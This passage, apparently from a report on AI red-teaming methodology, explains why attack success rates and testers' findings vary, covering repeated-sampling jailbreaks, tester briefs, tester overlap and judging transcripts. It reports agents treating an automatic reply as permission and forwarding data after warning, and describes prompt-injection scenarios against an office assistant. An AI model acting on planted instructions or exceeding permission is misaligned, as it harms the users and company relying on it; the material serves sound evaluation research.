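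Small details of the configuration had large effects in those ten scenarios. When Souly and colleagues added the sentence "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope" to the instructions, attacks fell from 26 in 50 runs to 4 in 49. Whenever Astra asked a question, the harness automatically told it to proceed using its best judgement, and in 44% of runs Astra treated this reply as permission for what it had asked to do. A team using a different automatic reply might well have measured a different rate.

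The rates have other weaknesses. Another language model simulated the output of every tool, which added some randomness, and Astra sometimes detected mistakes in that output. Souly and colleagues think that awareness of the simulation may explain part of Astra's behaviour. However, some runs ended before the agent could finish an attack, so a longer test might have produced higher rates.

### One attempt against the best of 392

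The jailbreak study by Huang and colleagues shows how much repetition can add to a success rate. It reported a rate of 89% for a new method and 31% for an older one. The study used chat models, but the same arithmetic applies to agents.

A newer attack method left the harmful request unchanged and varied the model's sampling settings, collecting 392 responses, eight at each of 49 settings. An older one spent 500 steps optimizing a string of characters to add to the request, then collected one response. With 392 tries, even a request that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance (1 − 0.99^392) of succeeding at least once, so the gap between their success rates can't show which method is better.

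Chouldechova and colleagues reran part of the study for *Comparison requires valid measurement*, with the same 100 requests and two models from the Llama 2 family. They took 49 responses from every setting to separate the effect of the settings from the effect of sampling repeatedly. The success rate of a single response stayed near 0.2 for all but the highest temperatures, but the best-of-49 rate rose with temperature.

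The average did not show how individual requests changed. At higher temperatures, many requests became less likely to succeed, but others went from practically no chance to a small one. A small chance adds up over many attempts, so a request that works 2% of the time has a 0.63 probability of succeeding at least once in 49 tries. The settings Huang and colleagues found therefore help attackers who try repeatedly more than they make the model easier to break in general.

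Chouldechova and colleagues then sent Llama 2 7B the 160 prompts from Chu and colleagues' comparison without any jailbreak, 50 times each at a high temperature. At least one response succeeded for 83% of the prompts. The best of the 17 jailbreaks in that comparison had scored 88% with about the same number of attempts. The two figures come from different judges, so the five-point gap may not reflect a real difference. Still, researchers should call a sophisticated attack effective only if it outperforms repeating the plain prompt.

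*The Great Pretender* (Monteuuis, Chen and Petit, 2026) proposes instead accepting a jailbreak prompt only if it succeeds on every one of k attempts, which has probability p^k. For an attack that works half the time, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 99.9%, and the chance of ten successes is 0.1%. An attacker who can keep trying needs only one success, but a developer who wants a reliable test case for a repair might prefer a prompt that works every time. A success rate can be misread even when the number of attempts is stated. In the browser tests of Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's automated attacker had 100 attempts per environment, but the 8.0% is a share of individual attacks and doesn't directly measure how many environments were compromised.

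### What automation changes

A pipeline can send Anna's email 500 times overnight. If the true success rate is 22%, as in her fifty morning runs, the measured rate will usually be within four percentage points of it, whereas five attempts could easily produce anything from zero to three successes. A pipeline can also vary the number of attempts by test. UK AISI has released a tool, optstop, that keeps running a test while the result is uncertain and stops once the estimate is precise or stable enough. Repeating long tasks can still be expensive. In the simulated network attack that Mathur describes, successful runs by the newer OpenAI model had a median cost of $168.

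Software can also keep much of the configuration fixed by restoring the same inbox before every run, serving saved copies of web pages, and recording the system prompt, the permissions and the harness version. Two teams that share these files are much closer to testing the same agent than Anna and Ben were. However, they will also share any mistake in the files, as in AISI's network test, and a vendor can still replace the hosted model they are testing.

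None of this makes the agent deterministic. A company that serves its own model could use deterministic arithmetic and set the temperature to zero. The planted email would then work every time or never, as long as nothing else in the inbox changed. But that would test only one fixed path, and if the assistant that workers use runs with sampling on, its owner still needs to know how often the email works.

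## How the instructions given to testers shape what they find

Even if the office assistant behaved the same way on every run, Anna and Ben could still hand in different reports, because the company may have given them different instructions. A tester's instructions, or brief, determine which attacker to imitate, how long to look and what counts as a problem.

CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, treats the threat model as the choice that influences all the others. It compares this to a bank hiring people to break into its own vault. If the bank fears burglars, it gives the testers lockpicks and rope, but if it fears someone who would persuade an employee to open the vault, it gives them personnel files. A tester carrying lockpicks would do badly at the second job, because the tools might make employees suspicious.

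### Two briefs for the office assistant

Suppose the company gives Anna and Ben the following briefs.

| | Anna's brief | Ben's brief |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | An outsider who can only send email | Anything that could harm the company, with or without an attacker |
| Access | A test mailbox | The mailbox, shared files and the operator's instructions |
| Time | Two days | Two weeks |
| Tools | A script that plants emails in bulk | The ordinary chat window and a log of tool calls |
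| Payment | A bonus for each new leak | A fixed fee |
| What counts | A company document reaches an outside address | Any action the worker didn't ask for, including an unsent draft |

Both briefs are reasonable. Anna would probably send many versions of the supplier email and might report two ways to leak an invoice. Ben might find that the assistant deletes meeting invitations when a worker asks it to tidy the calendar, and that a note in a shared file gets it to draft a payment request. Anna may notice the missing invitations too but not pursue them, because she has only two days and isn't paid for that kind of finding. Ben may try the supplier email once, see it fail and move on. Their reports would have no findings in common, though neither tester made a mistake. If they had swapped briefs, each would probably have found much of what the other did, but not all of it, because testers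 also differ in skill.

Anna's brief is close to one of CSET's example threat models, in which a prompt injection makes a company's assistant send out private data. CSET warns that a tool built for this threat doesn't fully represent the risk that the same assistant destroys digital infrastructure on its own while working for a well-meaning user.

### Time, access and tools

Feffer and colleagues' 2024 survey of six exercises found similar differences in tests of chat models. The testers who kept to easy areas were typically crowdworkers and people at a live event, who had little time and could reach the models only through an API, the connection that lets other software send requests. Risks that took more work to test may have gone untested. Subject experts had fewer limits on time and computing power, and some received versions without safeguards. They chose different risks and explored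 them in more detail. Because the people, time and access all varied together, the survey can't show which made the difference. Feffer and colleagues want organizers to answer questions about all three, as well as about the testers' incentives and whether their resources match those of a real adversary.

Tools narrow a test in ways that the brief may not mention. CSET reviewed 23 tools, 18 of which could run tests directly against a system. Some work like benchmarks, such as Nvidia's Garak, which sends a prepared set of prompts and focuses on prompt injection. Others are frameworks, such as UK AISI's Inspect, which let a team define its own tests but require it to supply the data and code. A team that can't program may have to accept the tool developer's threat model. Ben's brief was broad, but if the company had given him only Anna's bulk-email script, he would in practice have been working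 to her brief.

### Thirteen ways in which instructions differ

In a 2026 study, Feffer and colleagues collected the instructions behind 228 published exercises and methods, 38 manual and 190 automated. They sorted the differences between these instructions into thirteen dimensions.

| Dimension | Range in practice |
|---|---|
| Domain specificity | Any harmful behaviour, or one named area such as medicine |
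| Length | One line to several hundred words |
| Examples | None, suggested topics, or complete sample attacks |
| Definitions of harm | None, a short explanation, or detailed categories |
| Expertise | Members of the public to licensed professionals |
| Target and access | A chat window, or an API connected to a working agent |
| Rules of conduct | Forbidden actions, or orders to ignore ethical limits |
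| Role | Attacking only, or also judging and reporting |
| Evaluation | A yes-or-no mark afterwards, or a score during the attack |
| Format of results | Free text or a fixed template |
| Resources | Thirty minutes to two weeks; sometimes a cap on queries |
| Timing | Everyone together, or each tester alone |
| Incentives | Fixed pay, prizes, appeals to public benefit, or reward signals for AI testers |

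Two exercises meant to test the same system for the same harm may give testers almost entirely different instructions. The differences are often greatest between human testers and AI attackers. Instructions for people usually begin with a goal and often list things they must not do, such as deleting data, while instructions for AI attackers usually begin by assigning a role and commonly tell the model that no ethical rules apply to it. When a company compares the results of its human testers with those of its automated pipeline, some of the difference is therefore likely to come from the instructions.

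### An experiment with 45 sets of instructions

Feffer and colleagues then tested whether such differences change the results. They started with five real sets of instructions for human testers, from Anthropic, Meta, the Korean university KAIST, the security firm Gray Swan and UK AISI. A language model rewrote each set for three areas of harm (loss of autonomy, physical harm and psychological harm) at three levels of precision, producing 45 sets in total. The least precise version named only the area, such as physical harm. The next named a part of it, such as loss of life, and the most precise added a specific dangerous request.

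The same model, GLM-4.7-Flash, then acted as the attacker. It wrote 100 prompts for each set and improved them with PAIR, an automated method that repeatedly revises an attack. The targets were five open-weight language models. Of the 22,500 attacks, 20,812 had valid results after failed responses were removed. A judge model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored each response from 1 to 10, and a score of 6 or more counted as a success.

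Attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when the instructions contained examples and 14.4% when they didn't. They succeeded less often when the instructions included definitions of harm (15.1%) than when they didn't (18.7%). The success rate was 18.0% with short instructions, 14.9% with medium ones and 19.2% with long ones. Feffer and colleagues suggest that an example gives the attacker a pattern to copy, while a formal definition may set off a refusal.

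Precision had a smaller and less regular effect. The rate was 18.3% for the broadest instructions, 16.1% for the middle level and 17.3% for the most precise. The rise from the middle level to the most precise came entirely from psychological harm. In the other two areas, the rate fell with each step towards precision.

### What the mixed model adds

These averages overlap, because a set of instructions with examples may also be long. To separate the effects, Feffer and colleagues fitted a mixed model. If p is the chance that an attack succeeds, the model has the form

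log(p / (1 − p)) = constant + precision + examples + definitions + length + area + template + target.

The ratio p / (1 − p) is the odds of success. The statistical model estimates a separate effect for each of the four instruction properties. It mainly estimates how widely the odds vary across areas of harm, across templates and across target models, treating the three areas or five targets as samples from a larger group.

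All four properties had a statistically significant effect. After these adjustments, short instructions did better than long ones, although long instructions had the better raw average.

A typical change of harm area multiplied the odds of a successful attack by 1.24, and a typical change of target model by 1.31. An attack that works 17% of the time would therefore work about 20% of the time after the first change, or 21% after the second. Feffer and colleagues conclude that the choice of harm area matters nearly as much as the choice of model.

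This near-equality depends heavily on the choice of targets. Adding a proprietary frontier model, which resisted attacks far better than the other five, raised the variance between targets from 0.074 to 3.035. By the same calculation, a typical change of target then multiplies the odds by about 5.7, so the near-equality disappears. The comparison matters less for Anna and Ben, since they test the same assistant and only their briefs differ.

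The results for examples and definitions are also weaker than the number of attacks suggests. Only the Anthropic and UK AISI templates contained examples, and only the Meta and UK AISI templates contained definitions, so anything else unusual about those templates could have caused the difference. In a second experiment, a frontier model wrote the instructions and the attacks. Both effects were in the same direction as before, but neither was clearly distinguishable from chance when the statistical model allowed for other differences between templates (p = 0.083 for examples and 0.182 for definitions). Both became highly significant when Feffer and colleagues removed that allowance. They removed it because the template and the two properties overlap almost completely, but even with twenty thousand attacks, the comparison included only five templates.

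The results for length have a similar problem. The paper's example of a medium-length brief, taken from Gray Swan's template for penetration testers, includes an instruction to scan for exposed code repositories, which makes little sense against a chat model. Such mismatches may partly explain the dip at medium length. Against the frontier target alone, length had no detectable effect.

A higher rate could also mean that the attacker made easier requests. In the paper's examples, a short brief about copyright led to a request for a game concept inspired by an existing game without being a direct copy. A longer brief led to a request for a script to get around a login check. In Chouldechova and colleagues' terms, the instructions changed the distribution of goals, so the two rates don't estimate the same quantity. The choice of judge could also shift the rates, since the main results all use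 one model's scores.

### From language models to people

The experiment involved no human testers, and Feffer and colleagues say that it can't replace a study of people. It also measured harmful text from chat models, and none of the attacks tried to make an agent misuse a tool, so the percentages don't measure how often a planted email would work on the office assistant.

It is still reasonable to expect instructions to affect people. Feffer and colleagues cite Tversky and Kahneman's finding that people decide differently when the same problem is worded differently, and studies in which clearer instructions changed the quality of crowdworkers' work. Organizations had also given people the same templates that the experiment used.

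The direction of each effect is much less certain. A definition of harm may make a language model refuse, but it is unlikely to make a human tester like Anna do so, and she could use it to avoid wasting a day on behaviour the company doesn't mind. An example might help a beginner but cause an expert to stop looking elsewhere. People can also ask the organizer what an unclear sentence means, and published reports rarely include those conversations. This study isn't enough reason for a company to remove definitions from its briefs.

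### Standard instructions for human testers

Different briefs may produce different reports, so organizers could generate every brief from one template. In *STAR*, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) tried this with 225 human testers and a proprietary chat model. The brief for each conversation had up to five parameters: the rule to break, how aggressive to be, what kind of user to imitate, a topic, and in some cases a demographic group to target. The tester chose the topic, and software filled in the others at random. The testers produced 8,360 conversations.

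The attacks were spread fairly evenly over the chosen racial and gender groups, except for three groups for which the organizers couldn't recruit enough people. Random combinations also made it possible to compare groups without planning a separate test. Overall, the model was no more likely to produce hateful or stereotyped text about one race or gender than another, but it was more likely to do so about some combinations of race and gender.

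To check coverage, Weidinger and colleagues took up to 4,000 conversations each from STAR and two earlier exercises with more open instructions, one by Anthropic and one at the hacker conference DEF CON. They grouped the conversations by similarity into twenty clusters and concluded that open instructions had not given broader coverage. By their counts, the three largest clusters contain 56% of the STAR conversations, 52% of Anthropic's and 43% of DEF CON's, so STAR's standard instructions didn't widen the search either. Those instructions directed testers to the subjects the organizers had chosen, mainly bias, racism and medicine, while testers in the other exercises focused on subjects such as malicious use and personal data. The three exercises also used different people and models, so this is not a controlled comparison of instructions.

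Reviewers agreed only moderately on whether the model had broken a rule, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.50 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Some of the disagreement came from the wording of the rules, which left unclear, for example, whether a fictional story containing a stereotype counts as promoting it.

If Anna and Ben drew on the same set of briefs, any difference between their reports would no longer come from the briefs. A company that tests its assistant before and after an update also needs to use the same set both times, or it may mistake the effect of a new brief for an improvement in the assistant.

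The drawback is that testers stop looking for problems the template doesn't cover. Weidinger and colleagues also compared their STAR data with 3,165 conversations that real users had flagged as bad. Of these, 426 fell in a cluster about images and software. That cluster contained no STAR conversations and almost none from the open exercises, so an open brief doesn't guarantee that testers will cover these topics either. But it does let an expert follow a hunch about software. Weidinger and colleagues accept that fixed parameters may hinder experts, and suggest offering experts the parameters as starting points. For a first test of a new agent, that is probably a better use of a skilled tester than a strict template, even if the results are harder to compare.

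### A pipeline's author also writes a brief

An automated pipeline also has instructions, namely its list of attacker goals and, in an adaptive search, the prompt that gives the attacker model its task. A person usually writes these once, and every later run uses the same wording.

If the company turns Anna's brief into a pipeline and runs it every Monday, the brief adds no variation from week to week. None of the reports will mention the deleted meeting invitations, because the pipeline checks only for documents at an outside address. Anna might have added a note about them even though they were outside her brief. Her brief still differs from Ben's, but the company can't see the difference because it runs only hers. Another company that builds a pipeline from Ben's brief could test the same assistant and report a different set of weaknesses just as consistently.

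Readers can't account for how instructions shaped testers' findings unless they know what the instructions were. Feffer and colleagues found that some developers publish their full prompts, some withhold them to prevent misuse, and others mention red-teaming without describing the instructions. They recommend that anyone who can't publish the text at least describe it using the thirteen dimensions.

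An automated pipeline can quickly test one agent under several briefs to show how much the results change, which would take weeks with human testers. Someone still has to write those briefs, and if none of them mentions the calendar, the reports will probably leave out any invitations the agent deleted.

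## What individual testers find and miss

Suppose the company now gives Anna and Ben the same brief, the same test mailbox and the same two weeks. Their reports will probably still differ, because each has to think of the attacks, notice when one nearly works and decide what to try next.

### What testers need to know

Part of a tester's skill is knowing how language models treat text. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses a public competition in which people attacked AI agents through planted text. Attempts that imitated the model's own reasoning succeeded 4.3% of the time, compared with 1.6% for emotional appeals. Someone new to language models might well start with an emotional appeal, because such appeals work on people. But competitors chose their own methods and targets, so the gap may partly reflect who used each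 method and which agents they attacked.

A tester with a background in ordinary software security would probably start with the assistant's tools. They might check whether its account can open mailboxes it doesn't need, or whether it will run a program that arrives as an attachment. A method's success also depends on the kind of agent. Dziemian and colleagues separately listed the three most successful methods against coding agents, agents that operate a graphical interface and agents that call other tools. Only one method appeared on more than one list, so a tester who is good at attacking coding agents may do much worse against an office assistant.

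Other findings depend on knowing the business. In one of the competition's scenarios, the attacker tries to get an email assistant to mark a message as read, which is harmful because the message is about a contract deadline that the user will then miss. A tester who had worked in accounts might try to get the office assistant to change a supplier's bank details, which testers without that experience might not think to do. The change could cost the company far more than a leaked invoice.

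This knowledge doesn't help a tester who gives up too soon or ignores the agent's replies. If the agent refuses to forward an invoice and explains that the address is outside the company, the tester learns that the address matters and can concentrate on that check. A tester who only records "attack failed" learns much less. In the competition, participants could read the agent's response before deciding whether to submit an attack for judging, and they made about four attempts for every one they submitted.

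### When two findings are the same weakness

To compare the two reports, the company first has to work out which findings match. Suppose Anna reports that the assistant forwards invoices to strangers, and Ben reports that it sends email without asking the worker to confirm. An engineer who finds that adding a confirmation step stops both attacks would count one weakness. A manager who cares about consequences might count two, because Ben's attack could also send fraudulent messages in the worker's name.

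Grouping findings by cause can go too far with agents. All prompt injections exploit the same basic flaw in language models, so a strict engineer could merge all the injections in both reports into one finding. Anna and Ben would then agree perfectly, but the company would not know which of the assistant's tools to restrict first.

The titles of testers' reports are a poor guide to whether they found the same weakness. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) had ten professionals attack the same university network. One tester reported "Missing Authentication" and another reported "Unauthenticated Remote Desktop to Windows machines". The two reports have the same severity and the same complexity scores, so they probably describe the same unprotected machines. The published list contains 69 valid reports from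 the ten testers, which Lin and colleagues count as 49 distinct weaknesses.

Dziemian and colleagues had far too many attacks to match by hand, so they removed duplicates by comparing hashes, which are short codes computed from each attack's text. In practice only identical texts share a hash, so an attack with one extra comma counted as new. This left 8,648 successful attacks, many of them variations on the same idea. In another part of the paper, language models wrote more than 150,000 descriptions of the methods people had used. Software sorted these into nearly 1,000 groups, which another model and a manual check reduced to 27 methods. The number of things the competitors found therefore depends heavily on whether one counts distinct texts or distinct methods.

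Software can also group attacks by how similar their wording is, but someone has to set the similarity threshold. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), a paper on an earlier competition, linked attacks that scored above 0.9 on a scale where identical texts score 1. Dziemian and colleagues used 0.8. Neither threshold is wrong, but two attacks linked at 0.8 may not be linked at 0.9.

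### What the agent competitions show

The best evidence on how much testers differ would come from a study that gave several people the same agent, brief and time, had them work separately, and measured how much their findings overlapped. The two competitions come fairly close, because they gave large numbers of people the same agents and goals and banned or discouraged working together.

 

But people chose which agents to attack and for how long, and the published results mostly count successes.

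The earlier competition, which Gray Swan ran with UK AISI in March and April 2025, covered 44 scenarios and 22 models. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get agents to break their rules, and about 62,000 of those attempts succeeded. In the published results (Gray Swan, 2025), five people share the top score of 924 successes, and the next five have between 835 and 910.

The five-way tie at the top of such a large field probably reflects a ceiling on the score. Under the rules in Gray Swan's *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge*, a person could score only once for each combination of model and scenario. The five leaders each scored 924, which is 44 × 21, so they had probably broken all 44 scenarios on 21 models and had almost nothing left to win. The score therefore can't show which of them is the best or how far ahead they are of the sixth. The organizers ranked the five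 by speed. The leaders' total winnings ranged from $3,659 to $9,262, partly because other prizes went to whoever first broke every new scenario on a model, so they clearly differed in ways that the main score doesn't capture.

The tie also doesn't show that expert testers find the same weaknesses. The five leaders may all have broken the same 924 combinations, but the organizers had told them what to aim for, and they may have used very different attacks. In an open-ended test, testers also have to come up with the goal themselves, and Ben might never think of the supplier's bank details.

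Success was very uneven across participants. The ten leaders made up about 0.5% of the participants and produced at least 14% of the successes. The later competition, which had 464 participants, was even more concentrated. Its 50 most active people made about 88% of the attempts, and its 50 most successful people produced about 88% of the successes.

Dziemian and colleagues take this as a sign that a few skilled people strongly influenced the results, but effort could explain much of it. If the two groups of 50 were the same people, they averaged about 4,800 attempts and 150 successes each, while the other 414 people averaged about 80 attempts and two or three successes. The 50 and the 414 would then both have succeeded in roughly 3% of attempts. The busiest people may also have attacked the more resistant agents, in which case they would be more skilled than the others despite the equal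 success rate. Either way, a company that hired one of these 464 people at random would most likely get someone from the larger group, whose report might list two successes or none.

The results also depended on individual testers' ideas. Dziemian and colleagues searched for attacks that worked in at least three scenarios with only small changes of wording, and found five groups. The largest contained 63 attacks, all from one person, that worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Three of the other four groups also came from one person each. If the person who wrote the largest group had not taken part, someone else might have had the same idea, or several agents might have looked more secure than they were.

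Competitors are not a representative sample of professional testers, since they choose to enter and many of them barely try. The 2025 competition reserved $5,000 for people scoring their first success, and Gray Swan described a new $300,000 challenge, announced in its *Latest News* in October 2026, as part of making red-teaming accessible to "people of all backgrounds". The 2025 rules also banned automated tools, which professionals use constantly. The gap between the best and the worst is therefore probably wider in a competition than among the testers a company would consider hiring. The best competitors may be better than most professionals, though. The top ten in 2025 could skip part of the queue for job interviews at Gray Swan and UK AISI.

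CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* recommends competitions for learning what dedicated attackers can find, especially against models that resist well-known attacks. The organizers' records of who broke what could also support a proper study of overlap. There should be plenty of these records by now, because Gray Swan repeated the later competition several times up to August 2026, according to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

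### Ten professionals on one network

Lin and colleagues' study avoids some of these problems by using professionals, but they tested an ordinary computer network of about 8,000 machines at a large research university. Each tester received the same instructions, the same kind of virtual machine to work from and $2,000, and could work for up to ten hours within four days.

Every tester found at least one critical weakness, but the number of valid findings per tester ranged from 3 to 13. Eight of the ten found the unprotected Windows machines, and six found a server-management system that still had its factory password. Most other weaknesses were each found by only one or two testers.

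The published counts allow a rough estimate of how much testers' findings overlap. The two popular weaknesses account for 14 of the 69 valid reports. The other 55 reports cover 47 weaknesses, so at least 39 of the 49 weaknesses must each have been reported by only one tester. An average pair of testers made about 14 reports between them and had about one finding in common, which is about 9% of their distinct findings.

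The two testers with the most findings reported 13 each, and either report alone would have looked thorough. Judging by the titles, they had no findings in common. One mostly reported outdated software, and the other reported a mixture of careless settings and flaws in individual websites.

Experience explains only part of the difference. The four testers who rated their own hacking skill at 8 out of 10 had 5 to 13 valid findings each, and the four who chose 6 had 3 to 7. With so few people, that pattern could be chance. The time testers spent actively typing did not correlate with their success. Lin and colleagues thought that working habits mattered more: the best testers combined automated scans with careful manual analysis, while weaker ones trusted the tools without checking the results. One strong tester made a note to return to a directory server but never did, although other people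 reported a weakness there.

The true overlap may have been somewhat higher than 9%. The university repaired weaknesses that the testers reported, and if it did so during the study, later testers couldn't have found them. It can't have repaired everything immediately, though, since eight people found the Windows machines. One tester had also studied the network before the official start. The size of the network matters most for Anna and Ben. Nobody can examine 8,000 machines in ten hours, but the office assistant has far fewer parts, so the two of them should agree more often about its tools and permissions.

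Testers can disagree even when the target is small. In *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Security Code Review* (2013), Edmundson and colleagues hired 30 developers to review the code of a small web application with seven known weaknesses. None found all seven, and experienced reviewers weren't necessarily more accurate or effective. People who reported more real weaknesses also tended to report more false ones, so a long list of findings doesn't prove that a tester is good. Reading code differs from attacking a running agent, but both depend on noticing what is wrong without a list to work from.

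Usability researchers call this kind of disagreement the evaluator effect. In *The Evaluator Effect* (2001), Hertzum and Jacobsen reviewed 11 studies in which several people looked for problems in the same interface using the same method. The average agreement between two evaluators ranged from 5% to 65%. The effect appeared among both beginners and experienced evaluators, and for both cosmetic and severe problems. The 9% for Lin and colleagues' professionals suggests that security testers don't always agree more than usability evaluators do, even though whether an invoice left the company is less a matter of opinion than whether a menu is confusing.

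### How much several testers find together

If one tester misses most of the weaknesses, the obvious remedy is to hire more. Suppose each tester finds a share p of the agent's weaknesses, and whether one tester finds a weakness has no effect on whether another does. The formula for repeated attempts then applies, with testers in place of attempts, and n testers together find an expected share of

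1 − (1 − p)^n.

If each tester finds 30%, five of them find 1 − 0.7^5 = 83%.

That assumes every weakness is equally easy to find, which is almost never true. In Lin and colleagues' study, eight people found the same weakness, but most of the others were each found by only one person. Suppose a third of the assistant's weaknesses are easy, and each tester has an 80% chance of finding each one. The rest are hard, and each tester has a 5% chance of finding each of those. A single tester still finds 30% of the weaknesses on average, but extra testers mostly find the easy ones again.

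| Number of testers | Coverage if all weaknesses are equally hard | Coverage if a third are easy and the rest hard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 51% | 38% |
| 5 | 83% | 48% |
| 10 | 97% | 60% |
| 20 | over 99% | 76% |

With five testers, the company would expect to have found five-sixths of the weaknesses but would have found fewer than half. The weaknesses they missed are also the ones that a patient attacker has the most time to look for.

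Testers can also miss the same things because they often share habits and tools. In Lin and colleagues' study, all ten professionals missed a factory password on an older server because modern browsers wouldn't open its login page. The study's AI agents got in from the command line. Another tester using a modern browser would probably have missed the password too.

Differences in skill between testers cause less error in the formula. If Anna finds 50% of the weaknesses and Ben finds 10%, and they work independently, both miss 0.5 × 0.9 = 45% of them. Two testers who each find 30%, the average of Anna's and Ben's rates, would both miss 49%.

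### Estimating what everybody missed

The coverage formula uses p, which testers can't work out without knowing how many weaknesses the agent has. Capture–recapture estimates the number of weaknesses from the overlap between two testers' findings. Ecologists use the same method to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back, then catch a second batch and count how many have marks.

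Suppose Anna reports 12 weaknesses and Ben reports 10, and 4 of them match. Together they have found 12 + 10 − 4 = 18, so the overlap is 4/18, or 22%. Ben found 4 of Anna's 12, which is a third. If he finds a third of all weaknesses, then his 10 must be a third of the total, and the assistant has about 30. In general, if the testers find n₁ and n₂ weaknesses and have m in common, the estimate is

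N = n₁ × n₂ / m.

On this estimate, 12 weaknesses remain that neither of them found.

The estimate is very sensitive to the number of matches, m. With three matches it rises to 40, and with five it falls to 24. If a reviewer can't decide whether Anna's forwarded invoice and Ben's missing confirmation step are the same weakness, the estimate of what is left to find is also quite uncertain.

Unequal difficulty makes this calculation too optimistic as well. Suppose the assistant in the earlier example has 20 easy weaknesses and 40 hard ones. Anna and Ben each find 16 easy ones and 2 hard ones on average, 18 in total. They have about 13 in common, nearly all of them easy. The formula gives 18 × 18 / 13, or about 25 weaknesses. Anna and Ben have already found 23 between them, so the company would conclude that only two remain, when there are actually 37 left.

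The same thing appears to happen with real testers. Pooling all 45 pairs of Lin and colleagues' ten professionals gives an estimate of about 41 weaknesses on the university network, although the ten together found 49 and missed at least one more.

If the testers look in different places, the formula overestimates the number of weaknesses. Anna might spend her time on email and Ben on shared files. Their findings would hardly overlap, so the estimate would be huge even if there were few weaknesses. For the two professionals with 13 findings each and none in common, the formula would give no estimate at all, because it would divide by zero. The company should therefore use capture–recapture only if both testers worked separately on the whole assistant, with the same brief. Even then, it should treat the estimate as a rough minimum.

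### Disagreement as a way to find more

One could argue that a company should want its testers to disagree. Five testers who all think like Anna would find little more than she does, and the company would pay five times as much. In Lin and colleagues' study, the best professional had 13 valid findings, but all ten together found 49 weaknesses. The university learned nearly four times as much from the group as it would have from the best tester alone, because the testers had different habits and interests.

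A former accountant and a software security specialist are likely to miss different things, which is a good reason to hire several testers with different backgrounds when the aim is to find and repair weaknesses.

But variety helps only a company that buys several tests and combines the results. Most of the ten professionals, working alone, would have given the university fewer than eight valid findings, and the university couldn't have learned about the other forty or so from a single report. Variety also makes tests harder to compare. If Anna finds 12 weaknesses in the spring and Ben finds 10 in the autumn, the company can't tell whether the assistant has improved or Ben tests differently.

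Two careless testers who each overlook most of the problems will hand in different reports, so disagreement isn't evidence of useful variety. Two careful testers might agree more and still find more problems in total.

Even when disagreement comes from useful variety among testers, it is a sign that many weaknesses may remain unfound. Suppose two testers each find 12 weaknesses. If they have 10 in common, the company learns about 14, and capture–recapture suggests that almost none remain. If they have 4 in common, the company learns about 20, but the estimate of what remains rises to 16, so the company has more reason to hire a third tester.

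## Deciding whether an attack succeeded and how serious it is

Suppose the company gives Anna and Ben transcripts of three runs in which a planted email asked the office assistant for the latest invoice. In the first, the assistant attached the invoice to a forwarding message but left the message in the drafts folder. In the second, it sent the invoice to a mistyped version of the attacker's address. In the third, it warned the worker that the email looked suspicious, then forwarded the invoice anyway.

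Anna counts only the third run as a successful attack, because the attacker received nothing in the other two. Ben counts all three, because the assistant followed a stranger's instructions each time. Although they agree on what happened, Anna would report a success rate of 33% and Ben 100%.

### What the records settle

The mail server's records answer some questions about these runs, and a reviewer has to answer the rest.

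| Run | What the records show | What the reviewer has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Unsent draft | A draft with the invoice attached, and nothing sent | Whether preparing the message is enough |
| Wrong address | The invoice left the company, but not to the attacker | Whether any leak counts, or only one that reaches the attacker |
| Warning, then forwarding | The attacker received the invoice | Whether the warning makes the leak less serious |

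The company can settle most of the last column by writing a rule before the test starts. If the rule counts an attack as successful whenever planted text causes a company document to leave the company, the draft is a failure and the other two runs are successes. Some cases would still require judgement. If the worker had also asked the assistant to send invoices to a new supplier that morning, a reviewer would have to decide whether that request or the planted text caused the message.

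Severity is separate from success. The misdirected invoice didn't help the attacker, but it could badly hurt the company if the stranger who received it is a competitor. An attack can also succeed completely and do almost no harm, such as one that gets the assistant to mark a newsletter as read.

A single pass-or-fail mark can mix up more than these two questions. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng et al., 2026) describes tests of two AI agents by government institutes from eight countries and the European Commission. The tasks involved fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and some included prompt injections. Like Ben, the organizers failed an agent that carried out any part of an attacker's instructions, but they also failed one that refused the user's harmless request. An office assistant that reacted to the planted email by refusing to summarize the morning's mail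 would therefore get the same mark as one that forwarded the invoice, so the failure rate can't be used as an attack success rate.

The Korean team in the exercise saw agents warn against a harmful task and then do it, as in the third transcript. It also saw an agent start a malicious tool and then refuse the task in its final answer. A reviewer who read only the final answer would count that run as a refusal.

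### Cohen's kappa

To measure how often two reviewers agree, the company could have both mark the same 100 transcripts and count the matches. Suppose each marks 10 as successful attacks, and they agree on 90 of the 100.

| | Ben: success | Ben: failure |
|---|---|---|
| **Anna: success** | 5 | 5 |
| **Anna: failure** | 5 | 85 |

Agreement of 90% is less impressive than it sounds because most of it comes from transcripts in which little happened. Two people who each marked a random 10% of transcripts as "success" and the rest as "failure" would both say "success" 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1) and both say "failure" 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9), so they would agree on 82% of transcripts without reading any.

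Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance,

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Here, κ = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44, so the reviewers achieved less than half of the possible agreement beyond chance. If each had marked 50 transcripts as successes and they had still agreed on 90, chance agreement would have been 50% and kappa would have been 0.80.

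Anna and Ben would both report a 10% success rate, so a company that compared only the rates would not notice that they disagreed. But of the 15 transcripts that at least one of them marked as a success, they agreed on only 5. An engineer working from Anna's list would fix a different set of problems from one working from Ben's.

Kappa also depends on how common successes are, so the same two reviewers, making mistakes at the same rates, can score lower on a secure agent than on a weak one. Reporting the four counts along with kappa helps readers see whether a low score reflects rare successes or frequent reviewer mistakes.

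### Two teams on the same agent transcripts

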